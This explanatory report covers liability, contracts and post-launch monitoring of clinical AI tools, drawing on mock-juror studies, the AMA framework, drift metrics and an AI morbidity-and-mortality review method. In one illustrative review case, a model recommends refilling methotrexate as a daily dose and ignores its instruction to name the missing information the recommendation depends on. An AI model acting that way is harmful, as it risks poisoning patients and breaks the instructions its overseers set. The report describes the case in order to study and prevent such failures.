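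The radiologist's workflow also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that Bernstein's team gave 282 mock jurors one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

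Reading twice takes time, and more than half of the jurors still found against the radiologist who did it. The study also can't predict verdicts in real trials. Nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

Choi and colleagues asked about the hospital, while Bernstein's jurors judged a radiologist, so their results do not necessarily conflict on whether people blame the hospital or the doctor. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim cites, wrote that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to a belief that the person using the technology controls it.

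Some people blame the software itself, which can't pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors can first assign fault to the AI system, its user, the organisation that deployed it and the victim. They then divide the fault among only the user, the organisation and the victim, while seeing how much money each would owe.

Excluding the AI when fault is divided can considerably change each party's share of the loss. Suppose a juror in a hospital case gives the AI 40% of the fault, the hospital 30%, the doctor 20% and the patient 10%. If the AI's share is redistributed in proportion to the others' shares, the hospital's rises to 50%, the doctor's to 33% and the patient's to 17%. For an injury worth £90,000, the patient would then lose £15,000 in compensation instead of £9,000, although nobody has found the patient more careless.

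## Assigning responsibility to developer, hospital and clinician before use

Before a tool is used, the hospital and the developer can agree who must prevent each failure, who monitors for it and who pays if it causes harm. This settles much of what a jury would otherwise decide after a patient has been hurt. One principle is that every failure mode should have a named owner who can detect it, has the power to prevent or correct it, and must answer for it.

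The owner should be a person or a post. If the repeat-prescription practice names "the practice" as the owner of overdue blood tests, each member of staff can assume that a colleague is dealing with them.

### When the owner lacks sight, power or a reason to act

Whoever is responsible for a failure won't fix it if they don't know about it. The developer of the practice's software could make it flag letters that it can't read, but has no reason to do so unless someone tells them that this practice receives kidney results as scanned letters.

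Someone who is made responsible for a failure they have no power to fix will take the blame but can't prevent it from happening again. For example, doctors might notice that the screen cuts off warnings after two lines but be unable to change the display. A doctor who approves a draft with a hidden warning has still signed the prescription.

A party responsible for fixing a failure can put off the repair if it isn't held accountable for the failure. For example, the developer's engineers might learn from error reports that a new version confuses tablet strengths more often. If the contract makes the practice bear every loss, the developer may put new features that bring in sales ahead of the repair.

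*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where organisations haven't clearly assigned these duties or don't carry them out, even though laws exist. One example in the paper is the Epic sepsis model. Hospitals could measure how it performed on their own patients, as Michigan's did, but they depended on Epic to change how the model defined sepsis.

Often no single party has all the information, power and incentive the principle requires. The practice knows its patients and its post, while the developer controls the software. Whoever is named as owner must therefore be given what they lack, usually through the contract. If that can't be done, the failure needs a different owner or the step should stay manual.

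### Clinicians as liability sinks

The clinician is the easiest person to hold responsible, because the clinician made the final decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that this is often unfair. A clinician acting as a liability sink can take on liability that would otherwise fall on the people who designed, bought and installed the tool. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier described a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

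Lawton and colleagues give the example of software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or decide without it. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and seeing its answer may make the doctor doubt a correct judgement.

If a patient is harmed, the doctor is easier to sue than the developer. Even when an employer pays the compensation, the claim rests on the doctor's fault. English law lets the doctor seek a contribution from the developer, but the doctor has to show that the developer was also liable, and the developer may have excluded such claims in its contract.

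The paper compares this with Tesla crashes in which the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact. No driver can take over safely in that time, but under British law the driver would probably be liable.

Blame can also do lasting harm to clinicians. Some develop depression or post-traumatic stress after an error that injured a patient. Learning what went wrong helps many of them recover, but they can't learn it if nobody can explain the software's mistake. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to stop using the tool.

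This argument rests on how negligence law works, and few verdicts exist to test it. The HeartWise case fits the argument because the claim against the physicians survived and the ordinary negligence claim against the developer did not. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. But courts may be moving the other way. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do.

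### Why clinicians should still answer for some errors

US medical boards license and discipline doctors. Guidance from their national federation keeps responsibility on the doctor even when an employer supplies the AI, Payne (2024) reported in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*.

There is a good case for holding the doctor responsible when the doctor could have caught the error. A doctor who approves a drug while the screen displays the patient's severe allergy to it has the information, time and power to refuse, and should answer for the decision. The case is much weaker if the allergy was in a letter that the software never displayed.

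Removing clinicians' liability might also make them less careful. As an invented example, suppose doctors catch 70 of every 100 wrong drafts, and after a change in the law they catch only 60. The errors that reach patients would rise from 30 to 40, and the developer would have to cut the number of wrong drafts by a quarter to keep patients as safe as before. It might do so, since the same law would probably make it pay for more of the damage. Nobody knows how much less careful doctors would become, and the threat of a lawsuit may do little to improve the checking of a doctor who has eight seconds per draft.

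Lawton and colleagues would keep the clinician responsible but change what the software provides. It could predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient would decide together. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for a decision they understand and control. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that clinicians would catch more of the software's errors.

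Agyei distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, and a country could treat them differently. For example, the developer might compensate the patient for a bad draft while the medical board still asks the doctor to explain why they approved it.

### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says it builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern these tools. Vaidya reports that the AMA's main argument is that physicians shouldn't have to prevent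 clinical AI from harming patients when they don't control much of its development and deployment.

In the second week of November, the AMA called for federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports what it wants for each party:

| Party | The AMA's position |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended |
| Developers | A legal duty to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose the product's limits and performance data |
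| Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product |

One of the AMA's examples closely resembles the practice's scanned letters. An AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify what went into it. The AMA argues that the patient's claim should then be against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly a health system that required the tool, rather than a malpractice claim against the physician.

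The October framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A developer can indemnify a hospital against software faults, or a contract can make the hospital or doctor cover the developer's losses. The AMA presumably objects to clauses that make doctors pay. Such clauses move the cost away from the developer, the only party able to repair the software. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026), a medical commentary site, criticises terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician. It argues that such terms were tolerable for appointment software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment.

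#### How far to trust the AMA's case

The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their liability. Writing about the White House's AI action plan, it called liability a top concern for physicians and supported limiting it for AI errors. It also opposed a proposed federal rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA says the final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination.

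This interest is a reason to look closely at the phrase "used as intended", though it doesn't make the argument wrong. If the developer's intended-use statement requires the doctor to check every draft against the record, a doctor who missed an error might not have used the tool as intended, and would then lose the protection when it was needed. If the statement requires only the doctor's approval, the law could protect someone who approves drafts without reading them. Because developers write these statements, they would have a large influence on who was protected.

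The AMA also wants physicians to keep their authority. In a framework on the physician's role, it argues that patients will continue to rely on physicians for "accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. Physicians can't credibly offer that accountability if the law protects them from liability even for errors they could easily have caught.

#### The reaction

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in opaque software are hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, the trade group for US device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

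Neither position responds directly to the AMA's proposed shield. But if doctors and hospitals both look to developers, and developers resist extra monitoring, no one may be responsible for a failure that first appears after launch.

Bettelheim quotes no patient group, although patients could lose a lot. If a new law stopped them from suing the doctor, they might have to prove a defect in the software, which Lawton and colleagues describe as notoriously difficult and expensive. Compulsory insurance would help only the patients who won their claims. A shield for doctors would be much easier to defend if the same law let patients claim compensation from the developer or hospital without identifying the exact fault.

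### A responsibility table for the repeat-prescription tool

This table applies the ownership principle to six failures. The person who prevents a failure owns it, and whoever detects it reports to that person. The last column records the agreement between the practice and the developer, which doesn't stop a patient from suing either of them. A partner is a doctor who co-owns the practice.

| Failure | Who prevents it | Who detects it | Who can stop the tool | Who tells the patient | Who pays |
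|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest kidney test is in a scanned letter | Practice manager, by sending these requests to the manual queue | Receptionist who files the letter | Any doctor | Doctor who signed | Practice, unless the developer promised to flag unreadable letters |
| The draft drops one of two ramipril tablets | Developer's safety lead | Doctor, from the daily dose on the screen | Any doctor, or the developer for all customers | Doctor who signed | Developer and practice, in agreed shares |
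| The screen cuts off a warning | Developer's safety lead | Practice manager, using long test drafts | Any doctor, or the developer for all customers | Doctor who signed | Developer |
| A doctor approves a visibly wrong draft | The doctor, or the partner who sets the rota if it allows too little time | Pharmacist | Any doctor | Doctor who signed, with a partner | Practice |
| Nobody books the review a doctor asked for | Practice manager | Receptionist, in a daily check | Stopping the tool would not help | The patient's usual doctor | Practice |
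| An update makes the drafts worse | Developer's safety lead | Lead doctor, by rerunning the test cases | Lead doctor, or the developer for all customers | Lead doctor, who contacts everyone affected | Developer |

The practice manager is responsible for the scanned letters because the practice can divert them straight away, while the developer might need months to build software that reads them. The receptionist sees the letters first, so this works only if the receptionist knows which ones to report.

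Responsibility for the doctor's own mistake is the hardest to assign. Fully checking a day's 60 drafts takes 40 minutes, at 40 seconds each. If the rota allows only 20 minutes, the doctor can fully check no more than half of them. A partner who sets that rota has chosen to leave 30 drafts a day without a full check and should be accountable for the errors that are missed. If the rota allows a full hour, the doctor should be accountable for them.

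The practice and developer can simply agree to pay half each. They could also agree that the developer pays the patient at once and that they settle their shares later, so that the patient doesn't have to wait.

### The contract terms that matter

A table like this has little force if the contract contradicts it. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello advises hospitals to use licensing contracts to make developers bear their fair share of liability, and to negotiate over disclaimers that shift it to users. Mello thought hospitals had strong bargaining power at the time because many vendors wanted to sell, often in exchange for patient data. A hospital should count giving up that data as a drawback of the deal.

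The practice might aim for these terms:

| Term | What to ask for | What to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The developer covers losses from faults in its software, up to the cost of a serious injury | The practice covers the developer's losses |
| Notice of updates | Thirty days' notice, a list of changes, and the right to test first and keep the old version meanwhile | The developer may change the model at any time |
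| Access to logs | The input, draft, model version and doctor's action for every request, kept for years | The developer deletes the logs when the contract ends |
| Performance guarantee | A minimum for a named failure, measured on the practice's own patients | An average accuracy figure from the developer's tests |
| Right to audit | Permission to plant errors, rerun tests and share the results | A ban on telling other practices what the tests found |

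A low cap or a broad exclusion can make an indemnity almost worthless. If the developer's cap is one year's fees of £10,000 and a patient wins £90,000, the practice or its insurer has to pay the other £80,000. A clause that makes the doctor responsible for every final decision could cancel the indemnity for any draft that a doctor approved, which in this practice means all of them. The indemnity also depends on the developer's ability to pay, so the practice should ask for proof of insurance.

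The harm from a silent update depends on how long it goes unnoticed. The practice handles about 600 requests in two working weeks. If an update raised the share of wrong drafts from 2% to 5% and nobody noticed for two weeks, the doctors would receive about 30 wrong drafts instead of 12, without knowing they had a reason to check more carefully.

A performance guarantee is useful only if the practice can check it. Suppose the developer guarantees that the model misses no more than 5% of overdue blood tests. By the rule of three, the practice needs about 60 requests with an overdue test and no misses to be 95% confident that the guarantee holds. If the model misses one, the practice needs about 94. If 5% of its 1,200 monthly requests involve an overdue test, it would have 60 such requests after a month. For much rarer failures, a guarantee may be impossible to check, and a fixed safety rule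 would be more useful. The contract should also state what happens if the tool doesn't meet the guarantee, such as a refund and the right to leave without a penalty.

Logs can help either side in a dispute. Mello advises hospitals to record the exact version of a model they use, but notes that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. A hospital that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might therefore prefer a worse tool and less detailed records. Better tools and fuller records serve patients, as well as hospitals that want to find a fault before it injures someone else.

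### How small hospitals and practices can manage

A small practice rarely has a lawyer who can rewrite a software contract, and a large developer may refuse to negotiate with it. Several practices could buy together, using one contract and one responsibility table, which would give them more bargaining power and let them pool their test results.

Pooling requests matters most for rare dangers. If one request in 500 is for methotrexate, the practice sees two or three a month and would need about ten years to collect 300 of them. Ten similar practices together would need about a year. Each practice would still have to test what differs locally, such as how its blood results arrive.

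Mello recommends monitoring tools more closely the riskier they are. For a practice with little staff time, that could mean checking high-risk medicines monthly and the rest occasionally. It could also mean using the model for fewer medicines. Even with a good contract, a practice isn't ready to use the tool for a task if nobody has time to take responsibility for a failure that could kill a patient.

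### When no clinician sees the case

If the practice later lets the software issue some renewals by itself, no doctor signs them, so much of the responsibility table no longer applies. Nobody adds up the ramipril dose on the screen, and no doctor knows enough about the case to phone the patient when something goes wrong.

The organisation that runs the software must then take over those duties. It could have a clinician review a sample of renewals, give pharmacists a direct line for queries, and name a doctor who must contact any patient the software has harmed. Agyei's proposed framework includes ways to communicate with patients and provide redress, which matter more when a patient has no doctor to ask. Patients would need to know that software made the decision and whom to call.

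Lawton and colleagues expect autonomous systems to challenge existing law, because no clinician is nearby to take on the liability. Courts might have to decide whether to compare the software with a reasonable clinician or with other reasonable software. A developer could argue that the clinician's standard is too high, but that would mean admitting that its product is worse than the doctor it replaces.

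Some doctors have reservations about Utah's pilot of AI prescription refills. At an AMA meeting in June, LaTasha Seliby Perkins of the American Academy of Family Physicians said the academy supports AI where physicians can verify the output. She said of the pilot that refills for conditions such as diabetes and depression "are not merely administrative transactions" (Awesome Capital, 2026, reposting a MedPage Today report).

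Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its Utah pilot, but the ownership principle requires more than paying for harm. Before the service renews any prescription without a doctor, the company should be required to keep a record that an outside investigator can read, and a named person should have the authority to stop the service that same day.

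## Finding and reviewing failures once the tool is in use

A named owner can act on a failure only after someone notices it. Tests before launch catch some failures, but others can appear later, when a laboratory starts sending results in a new format, staff record things differently, or the developer updates the software. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring after launch.

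### What to watch

| Signal | Why it matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing or late data can make a sound model wrong, and software can count the gaps the same day | Data can be complete and still wrong |
| Calibration | Staff act on stated risks, so a stated 20% should come true for about 20% of such patients | The hospital has to wait for outcomes |
| Error rates by subgroup | An average can hide a failure in one group | Small groups take months to provide enough cases |
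| Override rates | A sudden change suggests that the tool or its users have changed | Doctors accept and override for many reasons |
| Reports from staff and patients | People notice failures that nobody thought to measure | Many failures go unreported |

#### Risks that become wrong while the ranking holds

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that estimates each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse, and a nurse makes extra visits to everyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more. In the second year, the hospital starts treating milder cases at home. The patients who stay are sicker than their scores suggest, and the real risk at each score is now twice what it was.

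| Stated risk | Patients each year | Got worse in year 1 | Got worse in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 28 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 80 |

The AUC rises from 0.82 to 0.85, because patients at greater risk still get higher scores. But every stated risk is now half the real one. The 200 patients with a stated risk of 10% have a real risk of 20% and get no extra visits. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would think the tool had improved.

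*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found a similar pattern in US health surveys. Between 2016 and 2024, the AUC of a model that predicts severe tooth loss fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 the model was predicting about 27% more cases than there were.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The study measured calibration partly by the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 generally means that the tool's high risk estimates are too high and its low estimates are too low.

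| What the system predicts | AUC before launch, in months 1–6, and later | Calibration slope at the same times |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

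In the intensive-care and sepsis systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUC had hardly changed. But the scan-based system's AUC had dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1. A hospital should therefore track both calibration and AUC.

Missing and late data gave an earlier warning than outcomes could. In the intensive-care and sepsis systems, the missing data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Software can count these gaps immediately, whereas a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days to reach the records and a clinic diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks. Loss of calibration was also more closely associated with missing data than with changes in patient demographics. These are associations from a single organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused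 the loss of calibration, but counting the gaps takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

### How the Mayo Clinic monitors its radiology algorithms

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built. Most outline organs or process images, and together all 17 run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff review the output of every algorithm. Before systematic monitoring began in spring 2024, the team often learned of a failure when a radiologist complained that a result was missing.

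Every day, software emails technical staff about crashes and high memory use, and clinicians file tickets to report errors. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the scanners, settings or patients have changed. Once a year, the team reviews all the data on each algorithm and asks users for their views.

The simplest measure, the number of runs per week, revealed two failures. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain dropped from its average of 29 runs a week to zero. The model still worked, but someone had changed the description attached to the MRI scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team had updated the routing rules. A prostate algorithm also stopped running after a change to the computer system. The team retired that algorithm because doctors already had an alternative.

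Run counts are less useful for algorithms that clinicians seldom need. One Mayo algorithm averages three runs a week, so by chance alone it would have no runs in about one week out of 20.

The cause of another failure became clear only at the yearly review. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck was crashing more and more often, but each ticket looked like a separate problem. When the team compared the failures, they found that many involved scans from new CT scanners, specifically those with very large images and thin slices. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on these scans before it failed. Specialists then had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround was 44 minutes, compared with 19 when the algorithm worked. The team stopped sending it these scans and began developing a new model.

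Software can detect all of these failures because the algorithm produced no output. A badly drawn outline, however, counts as a successful run until a person notices the error. For three algorithms, the team stores the outlines specialists corrected, so it can measure how much the specialists changed. The paper gives no overall rate of wrong outputs, so it is much stronger evidence that monitoring finds broken connections than that it finds wrong results. Mayo can rewrite its own routing rules and models, while a hospital that buys software may have to wait for the developer to make changes.

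### What overrides can reveal

An override records a disagreement between the tool and someone who knows the patient. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should learn from overrides instead of only trying to reduce them. The paper cites a review in which clinicians dismissed between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

A doctor may override the tool because it lacks a fact, such as the patient having stopped their tablets, or because the doctor judges the same facts differently. Either reason may point to a fault in the tool. But a doctor may also override it because they are short of time, have to follow a clinic protocol, or lack the confidence to start an unfamiliar drug.

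In the paper's example, software recommends a heart-failure drug to three clinicians. An experienced doctor checks the kidney results and accepts. A recently trained nurse practitioner, who has never started the drug alone, refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third clinician accepts without much thought, as they do with 95% of recommendations. The responses count as two to one in favour of the drug, although only the experienced doctor assessed the recommendation. Payment can also distort the count, because a clinic paid per visit has a reason to refer.

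These biases matter most if a developer retrains the tool on overrides. If 35 of 50 doctors refuse a drug because they are unsure how to start it, the retrained tool may stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's skill and giving more weight to overrides from those who know the subject. They work for Altitude, which has a system of this kind in use, and have not yet published a test of the idea.

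The repeat-prescription practice could let doctors give an optional one-click reason for each override. A pharmacist could then review a sample of overrides and a sample of approvals, since the overrides would not include wrong drafts that doctors approved. The practice would have little to compare its approval and override rates with, because none of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

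### What incident reports show and miss

US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose app, accounted for 594 of them. These products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may report more diligently and the FDA's database doesn't record how often people use each device.

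None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't state whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were classified as deaths, but the family's account didn't link the death to the device in either case. The reporting categories also suit broken hardware better than typical AI failures, such as poor results in one group of patients.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA database and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found nothing on 826 of them, including 22 of the 43 devices that had been recalled. The search relied on product and company names, so it may have missed some reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes the same difficulty,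 which arises because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI.

Half of the recalls came more than 15 months after authorisation, so a hospital that monitors a tool closely for only its first few months could miss the problem.

A rise in reports can be as hard to interpret as an absence of them. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation device for sinus surgery. The device had eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in about three years on the market without AI, and at least 100 reached the FDA after the maker added AI. The increase justifies an investigation, but greater use, a longer reporting period or more attention could explain part of it.

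Hospital reports are more favourable. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) examined a limited sample of reports from Pennsylvania's patient-safety reporting system. In most, AI had detected or helped prevent a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In a few, AI had contributed to the problem. One new monitoring program sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to notice an urgent finding.

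These reports probably undercount AI failures. A nurse may not know that a monitor contains AI, and a doctor may follow bad advice that nobody recognises as bad until much later. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the agency that collects the reports, now asks staff to write "AI" and the product's name in the description.

Some hospitals have added a box to their safety reports that staff can tick if an event may involve AI. MedStar Health, a US hospital group, has one, but its safety researcher Raj Ratwani called this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Staff often blame something else for the problem and don't tick the box. Duke Health is adding a similar flag, along with an inbox for less serious problems and reviewers who understand AI. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, also encourages the practice.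 MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* describes a Medicare quality activity in which clinics add an AI field to their safety reports and use it for near misses as well as harm.

Incident reports are useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had listed. They are a poor guide to how often those failures happen.

### Reviewing one failure: AI Morbidity and Mortality

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. In September 2026, Mui and three colleagues proposed a version for clinical AI, which has five steps:

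1. **Detection.** Someone notices an error or near miss, through a staff report, a check of patient records or routine monitoring.
2. **Intake.** The clinician writes down which tool was involved, what went into it, what came out, what a safe answer would have been, what the clinician did, and what harm resulted or could have.
3. **Preserving evidence.** Staff save the prompt, the output, the model version, details of the screen and any logs. This has to happen quickly, since an update can make the output impossible to reproduce.
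4. **Group review.** Clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists reconstruct the event, with a pharmacist if it involves medicines.
5. **Tracked correction.** Every correction gets an owner, a deadline and a follow-up check.

The group should be independent of whoever built or sold the tool, and it needs the authority to assign corrections.

The review group describes the event as a chain with four links. In one of the paper's cases, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis joins a new practice. Her old records list 10 mg of methotrexate but not how often she takes it. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and she asks for a refill. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommends refilling it as a daily dose and doing blood tests in six weeks.

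| Link | Question | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness? | Incomplete records and a bottle labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism | How did the risk arise? | The model accepted the label and did not recognise a known danger |
| Clinical pathway | How did it affect care, or how could it have? | A recommendation that could cause severe poisoning if the doctor accepted it |
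| Corrective action | What will change? | A fixed check on how often the patient takes the drug, confirmation of the dose, a warning about incomplete records, pharmacist review, and monitoring of similar refills |

The chain leads a review group to address both the model and the incomplete records. A group that concluded only that "the model got the dose wrong" might switch models and leave the records as they were. The case also suggests that better instructions would be a weak correction, because the model already had instructions to name any missing information its recommendation depended on and didn't follow them.

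The paper's evaluation used five illustrative cases and no real patients. The researchers gave language models written descriptions of the cases. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, four for each case, but both had co-written the paper. Reviewers who had no part in designing the method might agree less often. No one has yet tested whether these reviews prevent repeat failures.

Missing logs will often limit what a group can learn. If the practice doesn't know which version of the model wrote a draft, it can't tell whether a later update has already fixed the fault. Mui and colleagues would complete the review anyway and treat the missing log as a weakness to correct. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs and errors on a single timeline so staff can later reconstruct what the software did.

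### When to switch the tool off

A review may take weeks, and the practice needs to know whether to keep using the tool in the meantime. It should agree on a hard-stop threshold before launch, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a warning threshold as well.

Suppose that 5% of the model's drafts needed changing in the tests before launch, and that a pharmacist now checks 100 randomly chosen drafts a month. The practice might set these rules:

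| Signal | Warning: investigate | Stop: switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly check of 100 drafts | 10 need changing | 15 need changing |
| Input data | Twice the usual share of drafts lack a recent blood test | Blood results stop reaching the model |
| Serious errors | A doctor catches one | One reaches a patient |

If the true rate is still 5%, the monthly check will give a false warning about once every three years. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the check has a 55% chance of giving a warning in the first month and an 80% chance of doing so within two. Checking more drafts could detect the change sooner, but it would take more of the pharmacist's time.

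The rules for suspending a system over lost data or serious errors don't depend on a sample. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes suspending a system whenever its required inputs are unavailable, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists a confirmed adverse event as a reason for suspension.

The practice doesn't always have to shut off the whole tool. Mayo kept using its artery algorithm on ordinary scans and excluded only the type that made it crash. The practice could likewise suspend drafts only for blood thinners, or return to the previous version if the problem began with an update.

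Switching the tool off is safe only if staff can do the work without it. If a doctor needs one minute to handle a request with a draft and three minutes without one, the day's 60 requests will take three hours instead of one when the tool is off. The rota should already state who will cover the extra two hours. Staff could test that plan by working without the tool for one day every few months.

Stopping the tool doesn't help patients who have already received a wrong prescription, so someone has to search the logs for approved drafts with the same fault, and a doctor has to contact those patients. Before using the tool again, the practice should find the cause and repeat the relevant tests. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against retraining a model automatically whenever its data change, because the cause may lie elsewhere, as it did with Mayo's MRI scans.

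### Changing the original scores

The failure list from before launch contains estimates, which the team should replace with what it observes in use. Suppose the team had guessed that the model would miss a scanned kidney test in fewer than 1 in 500 requests, and that doctors would overlook about 2% of those misses. Both guesses score 5 on the radiotherapy scales, so with a severity of 8, the risk priority number was 5 × 8 × 5 = 200.

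After six months and 7,200 requests, a search of the practice's letters finds 90 drafts that missed such a test, because the receptionist hadn't recognised some of the letters and sent those requests to the model. The failure happened in 1.25% of requests, which scores 8. Doctors approved 30 of the 90 drafts without noticing, and a third going unnoticed scores 10. The number becomes 8 × 8 × 10 = 640, and the failure moves up the list.

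The team could make this correction because it searched for every case. It should be much more cautious about changing a score based on incident reports. If reports of a failure fall from ten to two, the failure may have become rarer, or staff may have stopped reporting it. Reports can justify raising a score or adding a failure to the list, but a low number of reports is not enough to justify lowering a score.

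### Learning without blame, and who still has to answer

Staff are less likely to report an error if they expect to be punished. *Beyond the report*, a study of safety incidents in maternity care, found that hospital culture and how much risk people think they face affect what they report. A doctor who approved one of the 30 drafts may be the only person who can explain why the missing test was easy to overlook. If the practice disciplines that doctor, the next doctor who makes a similar error may not report it.

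But patients are entitled to know who is accountable for the harm, and a review that blames nobody can look like a way to avoid telling them. US law can also keep some of these reviews confidential, which helps staff speak openly but could leave an injured patient with less information.

Mui and colleagues want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". In the kidney-test case, the group would make the practice manager responsible for improving how the letters are recognised, set a deadline, and check afterwards whether fewer of these requests reached the model. The manager would have to explain a missed deadline, but the group wouldn't look for a doctor to punish.

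The practice has already decided who tells the patient and who pays, so the review doesn't need to. Only the group's discussion would need to be confidential, while the draft and the doctor's decision stay in the ordinary record.

Some conduct doesn't belong in a blame-free review. If a doctor had enough time to read the drafts and still approved hundreds without opening them, the employer or the medical regulator should deal with it. The practice should explain this limit to staff before the first review, because they are unlikely to speak openly if they have to guess where it lies.
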